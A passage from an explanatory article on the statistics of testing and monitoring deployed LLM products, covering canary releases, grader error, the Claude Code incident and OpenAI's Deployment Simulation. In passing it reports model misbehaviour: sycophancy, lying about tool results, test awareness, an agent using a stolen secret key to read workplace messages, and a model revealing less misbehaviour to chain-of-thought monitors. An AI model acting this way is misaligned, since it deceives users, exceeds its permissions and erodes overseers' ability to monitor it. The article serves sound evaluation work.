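The difference is squared, so small declines are expensive to detect. A fall of 1.5 points would take about 11,500 prompts per version.

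The company can save most of this effort by giving both versions the same prompts. They will usually both succeed or both fail, and only the prompts where the result flips show which is better. If a share w of prompts gets worse and a share b gets better, the number of prompts is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(w + b) + 0.84 × √(w + b − (w − b)²)]² / (w − b)²

The statistics site Zarathu gives this formula as code, with a reference to a 1987 article by Connor. If 5 per cent of prompts get worse and 2 per cent get better, the net fall is again 3 points, but

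n = [1.96 × √0.07 + 0.84 × √0.0691]² / 0.03² ≈ 610.

The saving in prompts depends on few results changing between versions. If 12 per cent got worse and 9 per cent got better, detecting the same 3-point fall would take about 1,830 prompts.

McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the flips, the prompts on which one version does better than the other, are split more unevenly than chance would produce. Suppose that on 610 prompts the candidate does worse on 31 and better on 12. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 200 comparisons.

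In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) applied a one-sided form of this test to open models altered to run faster. Running Llama 3.1 8B again with the same command flipped 1.3 per cent of its results, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8 per cent. The test flagged none of these harmless differences. It did flag a variant that kept part of the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, which lost 0.79 points across 25,282 questions (p-value of about 0.00002). A rule of thumb that ignores losses below 2 points would have missed this loss.

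Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times with a little randomness on a set of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 never changed result. The remaining questions kept 86 per cent of the flips that a heavily compressed version later produced. Frequent tests then need much less computing, but the score no longer measures ordinary quality, and a new kind of fault could affect the dropped questions. It seems sensible to keep the full set for major releases.

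Tests of agents need more repeat runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, so a 3-point change between two single runs may be due to chance. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

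Teams can average several answers per question to reduce the randomness in the answers, but this doesn't reduce the randomness from which questions are in the set. In a 198-question example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because the team would then be measuring a different product from the one people use.

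Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the railway company translates 100 questions into ten languages, the resulting 1,000 prompts are not independent, because a question that is hard in German is probably hard in Danish. For a mathematics test built from translated questions, Miller found that the correct standard error was almost twice the naive one, which assumes independence. For a reading test with many questions on each passage, it was three times the naive one.

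Both versions must also run under identical conditions, including the same timetable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would have given one version an altered copy of the code and the other the original, under the same task label. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid.

A team can check its whole procedure by comparing the live version with itself, which should rarely raise an alarm, and with a deliberately faulty copy, which should raise one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method by Kaplan that includes both checks. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small, which would make false alarms much more common than the stated 5 per cent.

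A comparison that finds no significant decline does not rule one out. If 25 of 610 prompts get worse and 18 get better, McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of 1.0 percentage point to a loss of 3.3. A company that cannot accept a 3-point loss should not release on this evidence. It needs to test more prompts, and it should set the acceptable loss before seeing the result.

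Dashboards show many metrics at once, which makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 50 independent metrics at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Real metrics tend to move together, which lowers the figure somewhat. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by 50 and test each metric at 0.1 per cent, but the team will then miss more real faults. The railway company might instead choose three metrics in advance that can block a release, and treat an alarm on any of the other 47 as a reason to repeat the test on new prompts.

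### Releasing the candidate in stages

A gold-standard set can't reproduce live servers, real users and their long conversations. For risky uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests starting with a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs beside the existing one and nobody acts on its output. If the new system can issue refunds, it must use an imitation payment service during this stage, or customers will be refunded twice. Replaying past conversations is a related method.

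A canary release then gives the candidate to perhaps 1 per cent of users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains how the streaming company Netflix runs this as a controlled experiment, randomly assigning a small portion of users or traffic to either the new version or a copy of the previous one. Without random assignment, the canary group might consist of staff or enthusiasts, and a difference between the groups could come from the people in them. Developers of a conversational product should assign each user, rather than each request, to a version so that nobody switches mid-conversation. Requests from the same user are related, as translations of the same question are, so the analysis has to allow for that.

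Averages can hide the fault that a canary release is meant to find. Netflix measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the film. A new version may leave the average delay unchanged while making a few very long waits more common, which Netflix's engineers count as a severe fault. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. Similarly, the railway assistant's average response length might be normal even though some responses are empty and others are 2,000 words long.

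The team also needs a waiting period, sometimes called a soak period, before it widens the release. Weekday commuters and Sunday tourists ask different things, so a week is a reasonable minimum for a railway. Some faults also take time to develop. A 30-minute canary release will not reveal a fault that appears only when a customer returns to a conversation after an hour.

An A/B test uses the same random assignment, often with larger groups, to test whether the candidate is better. The choice of metric matters more than the statistical calculations. Google recommends following both short-term measures, such as click-through rate, and long-term ones, such as the value of a customer over time. The wrong behaviour can improve a short-term measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, did well in an A/B test but turned out to flatter its users.

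The team should write its stopping rules before the release begins. The railway company might return to the live version at once if the candidate pays even one refund twice, which is a fault that needs no statistics to confirm, or if a test shows that wrong answers have become more common. It could widen the release after a week if the data rule out a loss of more than one point. It could also set a limit of four weeks, after which a named person has to decide.

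### Why repeated looks need sequential methods

Developers want to stop a bad release quickly, so they check the results often. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies only if they look once, at a sample size chosen in advance. The difference between two equally good versions wanders up and down as data come in, and someone who keeps checking gets many chances to catch it at an extreme. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the result for equally spaced looks, each at the 5 per cent level:

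| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Checking the results an unlimited number of times makes a false alarm certain. Netflix had this problem with its earlier canary system, Kayenta. The system's tests were valid only for a single use, but developers ran them several times during a release.

If the team can plan when it will check the results, it can use a stricter significance threshold at each check. With five checks, a threshold of 1 per cent at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5 per cent. A threshold of about 1.6 per cent is strict enough, because each check includes the data from the previous ones.

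Other methods, called anytime-valid, let the team check the results as often as it likes. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the candidate is no worse than the live version. Suppose both versions answer the same requests in a shadow run. The team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 whenever only the candidate fails, and multiplies it by 0.6 whenever only the live version fails. If the versions are equally good, both outcomes are equally likely and the expected score stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. The team can therefore stop the test as soon as the score reaches 20.

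If five of every seven flips are for the worse, as in the earlier example, the test needs a little over 30 flips on average, or 450 to 500 requests. If every flip were for the worse, nine would be enough. The test can therefore stop early when a fault is large, unlike a test with a fixed sample of 610.

Such methods are in commercial use. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe a service that Adobe built on them and tried on thousands of real experiments. The methods are less precise than an ordinary test that analyses the same amount of data once, at a planned point. A sequential test can also run forever if the versions are equally good, so Lindon and colleagues add a rule that ends it once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

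Nightly regression tests also repeat a significance test many times, so a company that compares its product with the last release every night at the 5 per cent level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

### A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests

Even a well-designed canary release can miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a new version sends 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong servers, the share that Anthropic's routing fault affected at first in August 2025. Suppose also that these requests go wrong 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. The overall error rate is then 0.992 × 5 + 0.008 × 25 = 5.16 per cent. By the formula for independent samples, detecting the rise from 5 per cent takes

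n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0489) / 0.0016² ≈ 295,000 graded requests per version.

A canary release that receives 10,000 requests a day would need a month to collect them.

If the team splits the figures by server, it can compare 25 per cent directly with 5 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.0475) / 0.20² ≈ 46 requests per version from the affected servers.

The formula is rough for samples this small, so 60 would be safer. But the team doesn't know in advance which servers are at fault. If it checks 50 groups of servers and tests each at the 0.1 per cent significance level to limit false alarms, it needs about 100 requests per group, or 5,000 per version, which is still a sixtieth of the original number.

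The team can split the results by server only if it recorded which server produced each response and someone thought to split them that way. It could just as plausibly split them by language, conversation length, app version or time since the last message. Each additional split adds false alarms, and a fault confined to a group that nobody recorded will stay hidden in the average.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

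Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced weeks of complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in the product around the model. Neither the models nor the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them, had become worse.

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with the default at high, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April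 and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

The caching fault was an ordinary bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also forced the servers to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

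The faulty code passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that examined only the first turn after the pause would have passed, because the design called for clearing the reasoning then. To catch the bug, a test had to simulate an hour's pause, continue for several turns, and check that the new reasoning was still there. Comparing cache use in resumed sessions with cache use in other sessions might also have shown the bug, without anyone grading answers. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

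The last change came on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, a procedure called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It didn't publish the number of tasks in that evaluation or the uncertainty of the result. A loss of about 3 points would be hard to detect in a single run of 500 coding tasks, given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

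Anthropic started investigating the reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so the reports did not form a clear pattern. Two unrelated experiments also obscured the caching fault, whose cause took more than a week to find and confirm. One experiment ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

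Meanwhile, the user Stella Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it towards editing first (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). A comparison over time can't fully separate changes in the product from changes in the work people give it, but the symptoms fit the faults that Anthropic later found. The developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

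Much of the criticism concerned Anthropic's response. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Others suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said it never intentionally degrades its models. The two changes meant to reduce waiting would also have saved computation, so the published evidence doesn't show what motivated them. InfoQ also quotes an objection that Anthropic had changed the system prompt without telling users after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

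The three changes may not explain every complaint. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, had told one critic that a recent update only hid the model's reasoning and did not reduce it. In another reply, Cherny reported on five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort, and said that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected the cause was adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic left this out of the postmortem.

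Anthropic announced that more of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets, and that it will give its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried the reviewer on the old changes with that extra code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic will also run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and its engineers will continue testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that could reduce the model's intelligence will get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

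The controls on prompts closely match the fault of 16 April. The controls on gradual release depend on someone recognising that a change could affect quality, and Anthropic had regarded the caching change as an efficiency improvement. It would be safer to release every change gradually and to report results for resumed sessions separately.

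## Measuring how the system behaves in real conversations

Once a new version reaches every user, the developer loses the comparison group that a canary release provided, and users' requests keep changing. The developer can still count how often people make each kind of request and grade a sample of the responses, as long as it allows for the grader's mistakes. OpenAI also runs old conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often the model will misbehave.

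### When users ask for different things

Suppose 70 per cent of the requests to the railway assistant concern timetables, 20 per cent fares and 10 per cent refunds. After a month of strikes, the shares are 55, 20 and 25 per cent. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether new loan applicants still resemble earlier ones, turns such a change into a single number:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

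The sum runs over the kinds of request, and ln is the natural logarithm. Timetables contribute (0.55 − 0.70) × ln(0.55 / 0.70) = 0.036, fares contribute nothing because their share did not change, and refunds contribute (0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25 / 0.10) = 0.137. The total is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. The total falls between these, so the company should look more closely.

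The index can't show whether users are worse off. Suppose the assistant fails on 2 per cent of timetable requests, 5 per cent of fare requests and 20 per cent of refund requests, and these rates stay the same. The overall failure rate before the strikes is

0.70 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 20 = 4.4 per cent,

and afterwards it is

0.55 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 7.1 per cent.

Failures have become 60 per cent more common although nobody has changed the model. If the shares had moved the other way, from 55/20/25 to 70/20/10, the index would also have been 0.17, but the failure rate would have fallen.

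An engineer who saw only the rise from 4.4 to 7.1 per cent might roll back a version that had nothing wrong with it. To avoid this, the company can measure the failure rate for each kind of request and recalculate the total using each kind's old share of requests. If the result is still 4.4 per cent, the assistant behaves as before and travellers are asking harder questions. If it is 5.4 per cent, the assistant has also become worse. Even a result of 4.4 per cent leaves a problem to fix, since many more people now need refunds and a fifth of them get a bad answer.

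Small samples produce false alarms. With k kinds of request and samples of n₁ and n₂ requests, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly (k − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For 20 kinds, that is 0.19 with two samples of 200 requests, more than the strikes caused, and 0.004 with two samples of 10,000. A kind of request that nobody made in the earlier period makes the index infinite, so analysts usually merge rare kinds or add a small amount to each count.

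The index also misses any change within a category. Refunds might stay at 10 per cent of requests while most of them come to involve cross-border tickets, which have different rules. The system itself may also change how users behave. For example, a traveller who has had several good answers may stop checking them. At the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", in which people behave differently as they get used to an AI system.

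### Sampling and grading real responses

To measure how often the system fails, the team grades a random sample of responses from production traffic. It should decide beforehand whether it wants a rate per response or per user, because the two can differ a lot. If one response in 1,000 contains an invented fare, a commuter who receives 50 responses a month has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing an invented fare that month.

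The team also has to define a failure before it starts counting. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the program met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk in every group. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were measuring fairness differently.

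A developer can estimate how often harmful actions occur by checking a random sample of conversations, but to stop those outside the sample, it has to check every conversation as it happens. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI monitors all use of this model that involves tools, looking for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the model's users or developers did not intend and would object to. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of computing power.

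In both cases a model does most of the grading, and its mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the railway assistant reveals another customer's booking in 0.01 per cent of responses. The grader catches 90 per cent of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless responses. Out of a million responses, it would produce roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
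|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a booking | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8 per cent, are real failures. A team that treated the flag rate as the failure rate would report 0.109 per cent, eleven times the true figure. The flag rate also changes little when the true failure rate does. If the assistant began revealing bookings twice as often, the flag rate would rise only from 0.109 to 0.118 per cent.

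The team can correct the estimate if it knows how often the grader errs:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.00109 − 0.00100) / (0.90 − 0.001) = 0.0001, the correct rate. But although the correction works well for common failures, it is nearly useless for one this rare. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.109 per cent instead of 0.1, the same flags would mean that the assistant had revealed no bookings. People would have to label nearly 400,000 harmless responses to measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

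Checking the flags is more practical. People can read all 1,090 and find the 90 real cases, which gives a reliable minimum count. A second grader can reduce their work. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the false ones, 131 flags remain, 81 of them real. This assumes that the two graders make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both are versions of the same model. Neither method finds the ten cases that the first grader missed, and a person who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses would almost certainly see none of them.

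False flags can dominate monitoring results. OpenAI's monitor rates misaligned actions from 0 to 4, where 4 means that the action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that level 4 has come up only as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also traced one poor safety score to a grader that had marked harmless translations of disallowed content as violations, although OpenAI's policies allow requests for such translations. The company found the error only by looking at the cases behind the score.

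### What a sample without failures can show

A team may grade thousands of responses and find no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the railway company checks 10,000 refunds and finds no double payment, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 refunds in 10,000 are paid twice. At a million refunds a year, that still allows almost 300 double payments.

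Sheahan and Carroll (2026) put the corresponding limit for 100,000 responses at about 0.003 per cent in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*

The bound is looser if the grader misses cases. If it catches 90 per cent of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.9n), or 3.3 in 10,000 for the refunds. The bound also assumes that responses are independent, so 10,000 refunds to the same 500 commuters are weaker evidence than 10,000 refunds to different people. And it applies only to the kinds of request in the sample, so a sample from a month without a strike is weak evidence about refunds during a strike.

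### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Safety tests made up of difficult prompts can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to estimate this rate before release. Deployment Simulation has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the live model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
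2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. **Audit.** An automated process searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Freeze.** The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader prompt for each one and grades the responses. The share that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

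If the railway company replayed 100,000 messages and found 40 responses that promised too much compensation, its forecast would be 40 per 100,000. It could decide before release whether to accept that rate, then compare the forecast with the actual rate after release, a check that few other safety tests allow.

The method simulates only one response, so it can't show how users would react to the new model or where the conversation would go. In early experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in its estimates.

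Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the other three. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results, and one of them covered remarks by the model that it was being tested.

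The study covered only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and all API traffic. It also excluded conversations with attached files, because the software used in the study couldn't process them. A company that uses GPT-5.4 through the API to analyse contracts can therefore learn little about its own risk from the study's rates.

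### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

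The difficult prompts did somewhat better than this suggests. Three of their six misses were for extremist content, where every model passed every prompt, so they predicted no change. When they did predict a direction, they were right 7 times out of 10. But a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. Extremist content became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, and the replayed conversations did show an increase. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and OpenAI worked out the predictions for the other nine after it had the real results.

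The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so half the forecasts were closer than that and half were further off. Some were much further off, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
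| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation and behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low, whereas assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

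The simple assumption that rates stay unchanged is a strong competitor. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count was under that forecast, then averaged the scores. Deployment Simulation beat the assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain. Common behaviours influence this average most. The poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the excellent one for lying about tools.

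OpenAI's post gives this comparison only for categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which it considers the most important. Deployment Simulation did better than an assumption of no change in 8 of these 11 categories, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Selecting categories this way favours the method, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. It is also of limited use to a developer, who doesn't know before release which rates will change.

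OpenAI also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the published comparison uses forecasts filed weeks after the release. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors in its data, and both corrections made the method look worse. The corrected forecasts still beat rate estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), though Williams and colleagues no longer regard this as a confirmatory test. The forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13).

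All these rates measure how often the graders flagged a response. The grader for extremism flagged only 4.6 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so its false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.005 per cent. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.002 per cent would mean that over 40 per cent of those flags were false. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but both rates could still be wrong.

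### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product or because people ask the new model different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by using GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from its own release as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the results for GPT-5.4's conversations and the real rates had to come from the simulation, while any difference between the two sets of replays had to come from the conversations.

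The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main reason was that it generated the responses with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. It says it has since fixed this. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem in 2026, when an experiment on their internal servers helped hide a fault that Claude Code users were seeing.

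The age of the conversations also matters. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may come from edits to the system prompt. OpenAI had sampled conversations from the whole period of each release, and now thinks the most recent weeks would have given better forecasts. It later used the same method before releasing GPT-5.5, and warns in that model's system card that changes in traffic over time make the estimates imperfect.

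The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues say the audit would have found it before release, but they ran the audit after release, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in 700,000 real conversations. From this they conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses.

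This limit is almost seven times higher than the one the rule of three would give, because the team did not assume that the audit would notice a behaviour that occurred only once. It assumed that the audit would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would be expected to occur about 20 times. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit finds everything that occurs ten times, which nobody has shown.

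The method soon becomes useless as failures get rarer. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. As future work, OpenAI suggests drawing extra samples from conversations where developers expect trouble, then correcting the overall estimate for the oversampling. But if the new model can do something the old one couldn't, there may be no old conversations that require that ability.

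### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real or a test. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam question or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

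This shows that the simulated conversations look real, but not whether a model recognises them as tests. To check, the team searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. Such remarks appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of simulated ones and up to 27 per cent of alignment tests.

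OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were less reassuring. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations. A mix of earlier models had produced those conversations, so part of the difference may be that Astra remarks on being tested more often in all settings. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed awareness of being tested in 2.8 per cent of the same simulated tasks. A fair comparison would set Astra's simulated tasks against its conversations after release.

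Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks and Sol received 73, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read workplace messages. On tasks where neither model showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and the same system card describes Astra as less likely than Sol to reveal its misbehaviour there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour in its reasoning.

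### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. To replay a coding task exactly, a team would need the same files, web pages and network faults as on the original day. It can't safely let an unreleased model work on the live systems instead, since the model might delete or leak something.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent tried to read a file, for example, the second model wrote what the tool would probably have returned. It had four aids: the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network access. To test the realism, a third model compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. When the second model had no aids, the third model picked the simulated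 ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four aids, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about what random guessing would give.

The team had spent eight rounds improving the imitation against this particular judge, so another judge might have done better. In the later test with Astra, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending in 42.6 per cent of cases, which is still close to guessing. As the new model's approach diverges from the old one's, the original conversation also becomes less useful, and the second model has to invent more of the environment.

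The problem is smaller for the railway assistant, whose tools are a timetable, a fare calculator and a payment service. The company could restore the timetable and fares for any given day and use an imitation payment service, so it wouldn't need a model to predict what the tools return.

### A version with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64 per cent of the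 time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but it averages easy and hard cases. Sheahan and Carroll looked separately at six categories that mostly involve agents or tools, such as claiming to have finished a task, and found errors about 37 times as large as elsewhere. WildChat has few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting.

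Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger for some categories. For example, forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty were about three times further off without the chain of thought, presumably because the grader can't tell from the final answer alone what the model doubted.

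Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models they could compare, the order almost matched the results of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. This may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about rare, serious failures, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. The grader was an OpenAI model, which might favour OpenAI's models, and replacing it with another OpenAI model did not remove that concern.

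### What NIST found missing

Deployment Simulation covers a small part of what a developer might want to monitor. Rao and colleagues took a wider view. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, companies and universities. They sorted monitoring into six categories and published the results in March 2026. The last column applies each category to the railway assistant.

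| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of fares that match the tariff |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Delays and errors on each group of servers |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether travellers mistake an estimate for a promise |
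| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to obtain refunds with forged instructions |
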